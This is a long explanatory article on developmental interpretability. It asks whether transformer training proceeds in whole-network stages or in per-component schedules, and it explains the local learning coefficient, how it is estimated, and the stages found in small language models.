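# Do transformers develop in stages as a whole, or does each component keep its own schedule?

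## What does it mean for a network, or one part of it, to develop in stages?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. Its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, are random when training starts. It learns crude word statistics early in training and later learns to pick up patterns from the text it is processing. Some researchers divide training into stages of the whole network, while others follow single parts and find that they change at different times. Whether these two descriptions conflict depends on what counts as a stage and what counts as a part.

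During training, the model reads text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a confident wrong guess adds a lot to the loss. After each batch of text, an optimiser moves the weights slightly in a direction that should lower the loss, which completes one training step. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and most of what researchers know about development comes from comparing them. Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, comes with 154 checkpoints.

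One part of a network can have its own schedule only in the sense that some measurement of it changes at a different time from the same measurement of another part. The parts don't train separately, because the optimiser updates all the weights together to reduce a single loss.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position and updates it layer by layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, but every component reads from it and adds its own output back. A standard layer contains several attention heads followed by one MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately). Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

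$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{(outputs of the heads)} + \text{(output of the MLP)}.$$

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes three smaller vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better the match, the more the head "attends" to that position, meaning it copies a larger share of the value there. MLPs then transform the information that has arrived. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) defines a component as one head or one MLP, with its weights. By that definition, Pythia-1B has 144 components, because each of its 16 layers has eight heads and one MLP. A whole layer can also be treated as a component.

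This design allows components to work independently or to depend on one another. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs add together. Each head also works with a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, so two heads can easily work without interacting, as Elhage and colleagues point out. But every later component can read what an early one writes, so a change in layer 2 can alter the input to a head in layer 10. We therefore can't tell from the architecture alone whether the parts will develop separately.

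### The induction circuit

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one computation. The induction circuit is the standard example of one head depending on another. It continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Take the four tokens A B C A, where the right continuation is B:

1. At position 2, which holds B, a *previous-token head* in an early layer attends one place back and copies A's identity into the stream. Position 2 now carries two facts: the token here is B, and the token before it was A.
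2. At position 4, which holds the second A, an *induction head* in a later layer computes a query that matches any position whose preceding token was A.
3. The key at position 2 fits this query, so the induction head attends to position 2.
4. The induction head copies B's identity from there into the stream at position 4, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

An induction head's behaviour doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by what the head does on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must make that token more likely (copying).

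The circuit ordinarily needs two layers. Before step 1, the B at position 2 and the second A share no information, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, so a query has nothing to match. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads never formed in their one-layer models. They then altered the architecture so that each head could blend the previous token's key into the current one, which does the previous-token head's job. With this change, one-layer models learned to use a longer context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. This is much better evidence of dependence than seeing two heads appear in sequence, although the effect was clearest in small models.

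A circuit can involve more than one pair of heads. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-layer transformer trained on a synthetic task of matching images to labels. Three previous-token heads formed in the first layer and several induction heads formed in the second, with many-to-many connections between the two groups.

### What counts as a stage

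A stage is a stretch of training between two boundaries. To find one, a researcher needs something to measure at every checkpoint, a rule for placing boundaries on the resulting curve, and a check that something interpretable changes between them.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, supply all three for a language model with about 3 million weights and two layers of attention heads. They measure the local learning coefficient, which describes how tightly the loss constrains the weights. Their rule is to smooth the curve and place a boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of training time is close to zero. In a run of 50,000 steps, this gives five stages, with boundaries at about 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 steps. For the check, they look for changes in the model's predictions and attention patterns. The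 first four stages line up with learning which token tends to follow which, learning common longer sequences, forming previous-token heads and forming induction heads. The fifth stage meets the rule but not the check, because they found no significant change in the model's predictions or attention patterns.

A different measure can give a different number of stages. Olsson and colleagues tracked how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and saw one abrupt improvement, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The rule matters as well. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, date the start of a breakthrough in a curve $f$ at the step $t$ that maximises

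$$[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)],$$

where $\Delta$ is a fixed number of steps. On a score that rises as the model improves, this is the point where the climb speeds up most. But some step always has the largest value, even on a curve with no real break in it, which is one reason to insist on the check. And no rule can place a boundary more precisely than the spacing of the checkpoints allows.

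Under this definition, the measure can cover just one part of the network. For a single head, one can measure attention on random repeated tokens. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) counts a head as an induction head once its average attention to the correct earlier token exceeds 0.3, and as a previous-token head once its attention to the preceding position exceeds 0.5. Applying such a threshold at every checkpoint gives each head a date, though a crude one, because a score that rises gradually throughout training also crosses 0.3 at some point. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, instead compute the learning coefficient for one head's weights while holding the others fixed, and compare where the heads' curves peak, dip or flatten. Heads with similar curves can then be grouped. *How Do Transformers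 Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) compares the head weights in layers 2, 13 and 24 of Pythia-1.4B with a pattern predicted from theory, and finds that the layers evolve differently over training.

The check is harder for smaller parts. The usual test is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero or an average and measures how much worse the predictions get. In the model that Singh and colleagues trained, removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any other single head did almost nothing. Yet the strongest head could reach 98% accuracy with every other second-layer head switched off. The heads compensated for one another's removal, so ablating a single head can miss a real change in it.

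A single head may also be the wrong unit to track. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies transformers trained on sequences driven by several independent hidden factors, and finds that the task constrains only the heads' combined contribution, not how it is split among them. One head's curve could therefore change while the overall computation stays the same. In such cases, it is better to date the development of a group of heads.

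### Three patterns the evidence could show

Suppose that every component now has its own list of boundary dates. The components could all change together, they could change independently, or they could change at different times in a fixed order because later ones need earlier ones. These patterns make different predictions about timing:

| Pattern | Within one run | Across repeated runs | If a researcher delays one component |
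|---|---|---|---|
| Together | Most boundaries fall within the same few short windows | The windows may move, but the components move with them | The others wait if they need it, and keep their dates if an outside cause sets the timing |
| Independent | Boundaries scatter, and overlap only by chance | The order can change from run to run | The others keep their dates |
| Ordered by dependence | Boundaries are spread out, with prerequisites first | The order holds even when the dates shift | Components that need it are late too, and the rest keep their dates |

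The last column matters most because dates alone are often ambiguous. Olsson and colleagues found an abrupt window in which induction heads form, use of context improves and the loss curve shows a bump. This looks like components changing together, but they warn that their large models had only 15 checkpoints, which makes the shared timing weaker evidence. They also say the changes may have a hidden common cause, such as the model first learning to pass information between layers. Ji and colleagues found that the sensitivity of Pythia-1B's predictions to a component's weights tended to change along with that component's causal importance, but largely because of a trend shared across the model. A researcher has to separate such a trend from changes specific to one component before concluding that components share boundaries.

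Heads that can develop alone may still affect each other's timing. Singh and colleagues trained their network repeatedly from the same starting weights, each time with only one second-layer head active. Every head learned the task alone, at its own time, so none of them strictly needed the others. In the full network, the heads emerged in a different order, and one that was among the slowest when trained alone emerged second.

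Kangaslahti and colleagues reason that if one concept depends on another, the two must appear at different steps. The small model that Hoogland and colleagues studied fits this, since its previous-token heads formed mainly before its induction heads. But I don't expect such a gap in every case.

 

If neither head lowers the loss without the other, as Singh and colleagues presume, training should not favor either one first, and the two should grow together. A gap becomes likely when the earlier component is useful for something else in the meantime. Previous-token heads may be an example, since Hoogland and colleagues suggest that they could also help predict common short sequences. The order in which components appear to develop can also depend on what is measured. In the same model, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to read from and write to a shared part of the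 residual stream during the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

A single training run can also mix the patterns. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies an attention model simplified enough to analyse mathematically. Its heads first align quickly with the same direction in the data, the easiest one to learn, and then separate more slowly as they learn different directions. In such a model, the heads would share early stage boundaries but reach later ones at different times.

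### Blurred boundaries and missing boundaries

If large models show no clear stages of the whole network, there are two possible explanations. There may be no point in training that separates one stage from the next, because components change gradually or at scattered times. Or distinct changes may occur, but a measure of the entire model averages them away.

Many sharp changes can add up to a smooth loss curve. Kangaslahti and colleagues illustrate this by averaging S-shaped loss curves that drop at different times. The more curves there are, the harder it is to see each drop in the average. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports a case from BERT, a language model that fills in masked words. When the researchers suppressed one kind of attention structure during training, the model improved in separate jumps, first on long contexts and then on shorter ones, while its overall validation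 loss fell smoothly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the lack of a bump in the loss curve is not evidence against a transition.

Finer measurements can help show whether a boundary between stages is blurred or missing. A blurred boundary should sharpen when researchers split the loss by type of text or follow components one at a time, but if there is no boundary, these finer curves should be gradual or scattered too. Sparse checkpoints can cause the opposite error by making separate changes look simultaneous. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* raises this concern about the ordinary BERT run, where the jumps at every context length seemed to coincide at a point in training with fewer saved checkpoints.

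However, a network can still have a real, sharp boundary between stages when none of its components changes abruptly. Singh and colleagues traced the sudden drop in their model's loss to three subcircuits that each evolved smoothly and whose interaction appears to have produced the drop.

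## How is the development of a single component measured?

A score for attention on repeated tokens can show when an induction head forms, but only because researchers already know what induction heads do. Most components have no such score. To compare all of them, researchers need a measure they can compute at every checkpoint without knowing a component's role. The local learning coefficient (LLC), which Wang and colleagues adapted from whole networks to single heads, is one such measure.

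### The volume of low-loss weights

Let $w^*$ be the weights of a trained network, and suppose that no small change to them lowers the loss $L$. Now allow the loss to rise by less than a small tolerance $\epsilon$. The weights near $w^*$ that stay within the tolerance fill a region of volume

$$V(\epsilon) = \text{Vol}\{\,w \text{ near } w^* : L(w) - L(w^*) < \epsilon\,\}.$$

The region shrinks as the tolerance gets tighter. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the exponent $\lambda$ that describes how fast it shrinks:

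$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda} \quad \text{as } \epsilon \to 0,$$

where $c$ is a constant. (For some losses the law has an extra factor, a power of $-\log \epsilon$, which changes too slowly to affect $\lambda$.) Halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$. So $\lambda$ is also the number of extra bits it takes to specify weights whose loss is twice as close to the minimum.

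Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two losses that each have two weights. For $L = w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region where the loss is below $\epsilon$ is a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so the LLC is $\lambda = 1$. For $L = w_1^2 w_2^4$, the loss is zero along both axes, and the region is a cross whose area shrinks only like $\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. Halving $\epsilon$ removes half of the disc but only about 16% of the cross. A low LLC means that many changes to the weights barely raise the loss.

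When the directions don't interact, their contributions to the LLC add up. A direction along which the loss rises quadratically contributes 1/2, one along which it rises as the fourth power contributes 1/4, and one along which it is constant contributes nothing. If the loss rose quadratically in every direction, a network with $d$ weights would have an LLC of $d/2$.

The exact LLC does not depend on how steeply the loss rises. A loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2u^2$ has an LLC of 1/2 whether $s$ is tiny or huge. Lau and colleagues also prove that the exact LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables, such as measuring the weights in different units. Estimates of the LLC lack both properties, which matters a lot when researchers track them over training.

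### Estimation by noisy gradient steps

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC from how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights move a little:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big).$$

Here $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ samples of text, and the expectation runs over random weights $w$ with density

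$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the draws favour a low loss, and $\gamma$ controls how close they stay to the checkpoint. Lau and colleagues use $\beta = 1/\log n$. Wang and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 30, so an average rise of 0.1 in the loss gives an estimate of 3.

It may seem odd that an average rise in loss can stand in for a count of constrained directions. A single direction with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu u^2$ shows why it works. The draws along it have variance $1/(n\beta\mu + \gamma)$, so the direction adds

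$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu+\gamma}$$

to the estimate. If the direction is steep, the draws stay so close to the minimum that the scaled loss averages 1/2, however steep the direction is. If it is flat, the draws spread out but the loss barely rises, and the contribution is close to zero.

In between, steepness affects the estimate. Wang and colleagues use $\gamma = 200$, which puts the halfway point at a curvature of $200/30$, or about 6.7. By the formula, a direction ten times steeper than this contributes 0.45, and one ten times flatter contributes 0.045. The estimate can therefore rise during training just because directions that already contributed to it have become steeper.

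Researchers draw the random weights with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary training with two additions, a pull towards the checkpoint and random noise:

1. Starting from the checkpoint, compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch of text.
2. Move the weights slightly downhill, pull them back towards $w^*$ and add Gaussian noise.
3. Record the loss and repeat.
4. Average the recorded losses, subtract the checkpoint's own loss and multiply by $n\beta$.

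With step size $\eta$ and batch loss $L_B$, each move is

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{2}\big[n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w) + \gamma\,(w - w^*)\big] + \text{noise of variance } \eta.$$

One draw costs about as much as one training step. Wang and colleagues ran four independent chains of 200 draws for each estimate.

The best test of the method uses deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices with no nonlinear steps in between. Mathematicians have worked out the exact coefficients for these networks, and Lau and colleagues' estimates matched them closely, up to 100 million weights. Estimates for transformers can't be checked this way, and even for a standard image classifier, Lau and colleagues could only compare estimates with each other.

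Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give an algorithm that computes the exact learning coefficient for models with two weights, partly to supply more known answers for testing estimators. They point out that SGLD is not guaranteed to have converged, and that choosing its settings can take a lot of work when the right answer is unknown. Their algorithm covers only models with two weights, however, and a transformer has far more.

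*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that the LLC comes from, is best understood for Bayesian learning. Bayesian learning assigns probability to many weight settings, and between two regions with equal loss it gives more to the one with the lower LLC. Transformers are instead trained with an optimiser, which follows a single path through the weights, so the theory gives a reason to track the LLC during training but doesn't predict when it will change.

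### Restricting the measurement to one component

To measure one component, Wang and colleagues split the weights into two groups. $V$ contains the component's weights and $U$ contains all the others, so the checkpoint is $w^* = (u^*, v^*)$. They hold $u^*$ fixed and let only $v$ vary:

$$\text{vol}(\epsilon) = \text{Vol}\{\,v \text{ near } v^* : |L(u^*, v) - L(u^*, v^*)| < \epsilon\,\},$$

$$\lambda(w^*; V) = -\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\log_2\frac{\text{vol}(\epsilon/2)}{\text{vol}(\epsilon)}.$$

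Wang and colleagues call this the weight-refined LLC, though "weight-restricted" would be more literal. The loss is still that of the whole network, because a head makes no predictions by itself.

The sampler projects each step onto $V$, which for a head holds its query, key, value and output weights. The gradient, the pull and the noise therefore change only the component's weights, and the rest of the network stays frozen. The result measures how precisely the loss determines the component's weights, given the current state of the rest of the network. In the small language model that Wang and colleagues studied, second-layer heads that had stored more token sequences tended to have higher measurements, which fits interpreting the measurement in bits.

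Researchers can also compute the LLC using the loss on a dataset other than the training data, such as code. They can compute this data-refined LLC for the whole network or for one component. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that an induction head would have a higher value on code than on the training mix, because code often repeats names and syntax, and that a head storing sequences that are rare in code would have a lower one.

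Another model can take the place of the dataset. Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and used the divergence between its predictions and the two-layer model's as the loss. A one-layer transformer can learn only fairly simple patterns, so this version measures how tightly those patterns constrain the larger model's weights.

A theorem in the appendix of Ji and colleagues makes such comparisons harder to interpret. It concerns a loss that measures how far the predictions have moved from the checkpoint's own. For this loss, two datasets that contain the same texts in different proportions must have exactly the same LLC, because changing the proportions makes some directions steeper and others shallower but can't free a direction or constrain a new one. The estimates can still differ, because they depend on steepness. Wang and colleagues use the ordinary prediction loss, so the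 theorem doesn't cover their case directly. Still, a higher estimate on code may mean that the loss is steeper in the same directions, and not that more directions are constrained.

### Why the parts do not add up to the whole

The examples below show why a network's LLC cannot, in general, be split into shares for its components. Each example is a loss with two weights, $u$ in one component and $v$ in another, and its minimum is at the origin. Ji and colleagues use the last three to show how such a split can fail.

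| Loss | LLC of $u$ alone | LLC of $v$ alone | Sum | LLC of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2 + v^2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| $(u+v)^2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $(v+u^2)^2$ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| $u^2v^2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the second row, both weights push the output in the same direction. With $v$ frozen at zero, the loss is $u^2$, so $u$ has an LLC of 1/2. With $u$ frozen at zero, $v$ has the same LLC. When both can move, an increase in one can cancel a decrease in the other, so the low-loss region is a strip along the line $u = -v$, and its area shrinks like $\epsilon^{1/2}$. Adding the two separate LLCs would therefore count a single constraint twice.

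The last row shows the opposite case. If either weight is frozen at zero, the loss is zero whatever the other weight's value, so each weight alone has an LLC of 0. But the loss rises if both move, and the pair has an LLC of 1/2. Ji and colleagues derive this loss from a model with output $a + b - ab$ at $a = b = 1$. Setting either $a$ or $b$ to zero leaves the output at 1, while setting both to zero reduces it to 0. Each part fully backs up the other, so no measurement of a single part can show that the pair matters.

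For a quadratic loss, only the first kind of error can occur. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and let $A = (n\beta/\gamma)H$. The estimate for the whole group is $\tfrac{1}{2}\text{tr}[A(I+A)^{-1}]$, and the estimate for component $j$ is the same expression with only its own block $A_{jj}$. Ji and colleagues prove that

$$\hat\lambda_{\text{joint}} \le \sum_j \hat\lambda_j.$$

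The proof uses the identity $A(I+A)^{-1} = I - (I+A)^{-1}$. The block of $(I+A)^{-1}$ for component $j$ is at least as large as $(I+A_{jj})^{-1}$, so the joint estimate subtracts at least as much as the separate ones. The two sides are equal when the blocks of $A$ that link different components are zero, meaning that moving one component never changes the slope of the loss along another's weights. The inequality does not apply to the loss $u^2v^2$ because its second derivatives all vanish at the origin.

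The gap depends on the sampling settings. For $(u+v)^2$, let $s = 2n\beta/\gamma$. The joint estimate is $s/(1+2s)$ and the sum of the separate estimates is $s/(1+s)$. At $s = 100$ these are about 0.50 and 0.99, while at $s = 0.01$ they are almost identical. With weak sampling, every estimate is close to half the trace of $A$, and traces add exactly.

In one of the few joint measurements on a real language model, Ji and colleagues report a joint estimate of 3.90 for the eight first-layer heads of Pythia-1B. The heads' separate estimates sum to 4.14, a gap of 5.8%. The direction of the gap agrees with the theorem, but the settings were in the weak range, so the small gap is poor evidence that the heads work separately. Removing all eight heads together does far more damage than the total damage from removing each one alone.

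So adding up the component curves doesn't give the curve of the whole network. A change in how two components work together can produce a boundary in the whole-network curve while both component curves stay flat, as in the last row of the table.

### A curve can move because other weights changed

The weight-restricted LLC treats the rest of the network as fixed at each checkpoint, but the rest of the network changes between checkpoints. Suppose a component has one weight $v$ and a later component multiplies its output by $c$, giving a loss of $(cv)^2$ near the minimum at $v = 0$. If $c$ is zero, $v$ has an LLC of 0 because the component's output doesn't affect the loss. Once $c$ is nonzero, $v$ has an LLC of 1/2, even though $v$ hasn't changed. The estimated LLC changes more gradually. With the settings Wang and colleagues used, it is about 0.03 at $c = 0.5$ and 0.44 at $c = 5$.

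Ji and colleagues measured the size of this effect in Pythia-1B using the Fisher trace, which is the total sensitivity of the model's predictions to small changes in a component's weights. The Fisher trace is the Hessian trace for a loss that measures divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, and the LLC estimate is proportional to it under weak sampling.

They followed 33 components through 28 checkpoints. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they divided the network's weights into three groups: the component's own weights, the weights before it, and the rest, most of which come after it. They measured the component's Fisher trace under all eight combinations of old and new groups, then used Shapley values to divide the change in the trace among the three groups. A group's Shapley value is the average effect of switching it from old to new, taken over every order in which the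 groups could switch.

Where the trace changed by more than 5%, the component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the attributed change, the weights before it for 35%, and the rest for 44%. Changes to a head's trace came mostly from the weights after it, while changes to an MLP's trace came mostly from the weights before it. The exact shares deserve some caution because the hybrid networks mix checkpoints that are often thousands of steps apart, so they do not occur during training. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat a component's curve as a record of changes inside that component.

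A boundary in the curve marks when the network's loss changes how tightly it constrains the component's weights. The component may have reached its final form earlier, with later layers only now learning to use it. To find out whether the component's own weights changed, a researcher has to compare them before and after the boundary or put the later weights into the earlier network.

### How curvature and ablation compare

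The Hessian trace is the simplest alternative to the LLC because it just adds up the curvature in all directions. Wang and colleagues estimated it by averaging $z^\top H z$ over random vectors $z$ with entries of $+1$ and $-1$, where $H$ is the Hessian. This takes about as much computing as estimating the LLC. As with the LLC, the trace can be restricted to a component by treating the loss as a function of that component's weights only.

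The trace needs less tuning than the LLC and is more common in the literature, but it captures nothing beyond second order. For example, the loss $u^4$ has a trace of zero at its minimum, as does a loss that doesn't depend on $u$, but the LLC of $u^4$ is 1/4.

Wang and colleagues compared the trace with the LLC on the 3-million-parameter model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages. The trace of the full model changed at the stage boundaries near steps 900 and 8,500 but not at the one near step 6,500. At the end of training, the LLC mostly stopped increasing while the trace kept rising.

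For single heads, the trace separated some functional types, but the curves were noisy. Several had ragged plateaus where the LLC curves had clear peaks, which makes boundaries hard to place. On code, the traces were too noisy to support a conclusion. Wang and colleagues also tried the Fisher trace on the full model, with similar but noisier results. They had less success with the rank of the Hessian. Half the rank is a lower bound on the exact LLC, but estimating the rank requires choosing a cutoff between zero and nonzero curvature, and the results depended heavily on that cutoff.

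Agreement between the two measures is some evidence that both are right, because the trace uses second derivatives at a single point, while the LLC estimate uses losses and gradients at many nearby points. An error in one is unlikely to show up in the other. But the strength of this evidence also depends on the sampling settings. When Ji and colleagues sampled weakly and close to the final checkpoint of Pythia-1B, the LLC estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a rank correlation of 0.997. At those settings, the LLC estimate adds very little to the trace, despite being much more elaborate.

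Ablation changes a component's output without changing its weights. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with zero, with its average, or with its output on a different text. The three methods gave curves of mostly similar shape, but using the output on a different text separated the types of head most clearly. That method also ranked the heads at the end of training in nearly the same order as the weight-restricted LLC.

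Neither method was better throughout. Ablation picked out one first-layer head that behaved unusually for much of training, but the LLC better indicated which type of head it became. The LLC also distinguished one of the two induction heads more clearly. Ablation usually takes less compute, but a researcher has to choose what to replace the component's output with, and the theory doesn't favour any particular choice.

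The two methods are bound to disagree sometimes because they measure different things. Ji and colleagues give the example of an output whose average is $s\theta$, with $\theta = 1$ at the checkpoint. The LLC of $\theta$ is 1/2 for every $s$, since there is always one constraint. The damage from setting $\theta$ to zero is $s^2/2$, which can be arbitrarily small or large depending on $s$.

Replacing a component's output with its average can also miss the component's importance. If a component writes the same vector at a given position whatever the text is, replacing its output with the average for that position changes nothing, even though the model may depend heavily on the component and its LLC is above zero.

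### What the estimates can and cannot support

The LLC is defined at a local minimum of the loss, but a checkpoint from the middle of training is almost never at one. The sampler can therefore reach parameters with a lower loss than the checkpoint's. This lowers the estimate and can even make it negative, although the true LLC cannot be.

The estimate can turn negative even when a checkpoint is close to a minimum. Ji and colleagues work out the case of a loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(u-b)^2$ for a checkpoint at $u = 0$, a distance $b$ from the minimum. With the settings that Wang and colleagues used, the estimate turns negative once $b$ exceeds about 0.13, where the checkpoint's loss is less than 0.01 above the minimum. A dip in a component's curve could therefore mean either that the loss constrains its weights less or that the component has not yet reached a minimum.

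Ji and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which is zero at the checkpoint and can't go lower. However, the measurement then describes what holds the current predictions in place, whether or not they are good. The sampler can also still drift far from the checkpoint. In a billion-parameter model, SGLD under standard settings moved the weights far enough to change the predictions.

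Since nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer component, Wang and colleagues don't claim that the sizes of their estimates are accurate. They do expect the estimates to rank components correctly, so a head with a higher estimate than another should also have a higher true LLC. A check by Ji and colleagues gives this some support. Averaging over only the later sampling steps, instead of all of them, nearly doubled the typical estimate, yet the two rankings of components had a median correlation of 0.994. The check tested only one choice among many, in a setup where the sampler had moved the weights a long way.

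Dating a stage means comparing a component with itself at different checkpoints, while the rest of the network and the scale of the weights are changing. The choice of units matters because the noise and the pull act on the weights in particular units. Ji and colleagues computed the Fisher trace of seven components in two ways, scaling the weights either by their typical size at the end of training or by their size at the current checkpoint. The median rank correlation between the two versions of a component's curve was only 0.60, so some of the rises and falls in such a curve come from the growth of the weights.

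The measurement settings can also move the stage boundaries. Wang and colleagues recomputed the full-model curve on several datasets, and on some of them the third stage ran from about step 5,500 to 8,000, instead of 6,500 to 8,500 as in the original analysis. They suspect the shift came more from a small change in $n\beta$, from 23 to 30, than from the change of data. Comparing components under identical settings should remove some of this error, but not all, because changing $n\beta$ affects steep and shallow directions differently. If two heads peak within a thousand steps of each other, it is worth repeating the measurement at another value of $n\beta$ before concluding that one came first.

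## What is the evidence for stages of the whole network?

The most detailed evidence comes from the 3-million-weight language model in which Hoogland and colleagues found five stages. The model has two layers with eight attention heads each and no MLPs. They trained it on part of the Pile, a large public collection of English text. Other studies have since reported phases in models with up to 12 billion weights, but they used different measures and mostly placed the boundaries elsewhere.

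### Why a plateau counts as a boundary

The idea of placing a boundary wherever the LLC curve levels off comes from Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner that has seen $n$ samples favours the region of weights with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

$$F \approx n\,L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L_n(w^*)$ is the loss at the best point in the region and $\lambda$ is the LLC there. With few samples, a region with a low LLC can win despite a higher loss. As $n$ grows, the loss matters more. Region B, with a lower loss and a higher LLC, overtakes region A once

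$$n\,(L_A - L_B) > (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n.$$

If B's loss is 0.01 lower than A's and its LLC is 5 higher, the learner switches from A to B at around 4,200 samples. The learner's LLC stays near $\lambda_A$ before the switch and near $\lambda_B$ after it, so the LLC is flat between changes.

Hoogland and colleagues use this only as an analogy for ordinary training. They measure the slope of the LLC curve against the logarithm of the training step because the LLC changes more slowly late in training. The slope passes through zero at a peak or a dip. It may never reach zero where the curve only levels off briefly during a rise, so there they accept the smallest value if it is below a set tolerance.

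The result depends on the tolerance, the amount of smoothing, the checkpoint spacing and the use of log time. Log time multiplies the slope at step $t$ by $t$, which leaves true zeros in place but can change which near-zeros pass the tolerance. Once a researcher has fixed these settings, though, the division needs no further human judgement.

### Five stages in 50,000 steps

| Stage | Ends at step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What develops |
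|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Prediction from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens; use of position |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form; use of earlier text improves |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

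The first two stages take up 13% of the training steps but account for about 80% of the fall in loss.

In LM1, the model learns bigrams, meaning which token tends to follow which. Hoogland and colleagues compared its predictions with the bigram frequencies in the training data and found the closest match around step 900, when the cross-entropy was only 0.3 above the lowest possible value. The vocabulary has just 5,000 tokens, so many words are split into pieces, and learning bigrams includes learning to finish these words. After "te", for example, the model learns to expect "ll".

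The model starts to use position information in stage LM2. Until about step 900, setting this information to zero barely changed the loss, but after that it clearly raised the loss. The model also gets better at predicting common longer sequences, such as the pieces of "Linux" and "Python". To rule out a general improvement in using context, Hoogland and colleagues compared the loss on the last token of 1,000 common sequences with the loss at the same position in ordinary text. The ratio of the two losses improved sharply during this stage.

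The induction circuit forms over the next two stages, LM3 and LM4. Throughout both stages, two first-layer heads attend more and more to the preceding token. In LM4, two second-layer heads become induction heads, and the model gets better at predicting late tokens relative to early ones. For example, once "Dursley" has appeared in a text, the model can complete the name the next time.

LM5 is harder to interpret. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a later study that uses the same five stages, lists the main changes in LM5 as undetermined. But the loss falls almost as much in LM5 as in LM4, so the model must be learning something. Hoogland and colleagues may not have had a measure for it, and Wang and colleagues, who measured each attention head separately, did find changes in this period.

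The stages match behaviour better at some boundaries than at others. At step 900, the bigram score reverses direction just as position information becomes useful, and these are quite different measurements. The previous-token heads give weaker support for the boundary at step 8,500, because their scores keep rising past it. A score that rises slowly will overlap with some stage wherever the boundaries are, so scores that start changing, stop changing or reverse direction at a boundary are better evidence.

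Wang and colleagues also checked the stages by comparing their two-layer model with two simpler transformers. The comparison with a transformer that has no attention layers, and so can use only the current token, shows the bigram stage. The comparison with a one-layer transformer shows the stage of longer sequences. The two-layer model starts to behave differently from the one-layer model around LM3, when the induction circuit begins to form. These comparisons support the order of the stages without relying on hand-picked examples of what the model has learned.

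### Repeat runs and other kinds of text

Hoogland and colleagues trained the language model with five random seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the order of the data. LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five runs. In three of them, the last stage split in two. LLC estimates are noisy late in training, so it is unclear whether the split is real.

They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights on a very different task. Each input is a list of pairs $(x, y)$ where $y = t \cdot x$ plus noise, and the model has to predict the last $y$ without being told the vector $t$. The LLC curve again gave five stages, ending at steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000, 320,000 and 500,000:

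- In the first stage, the model learns to predict zero whatever the examples are, which is the best guess for a model that ignores them. The LLC rises by 21.
- In the second, it learns to work out $t$ from the examples, and the LLC rises by 149.
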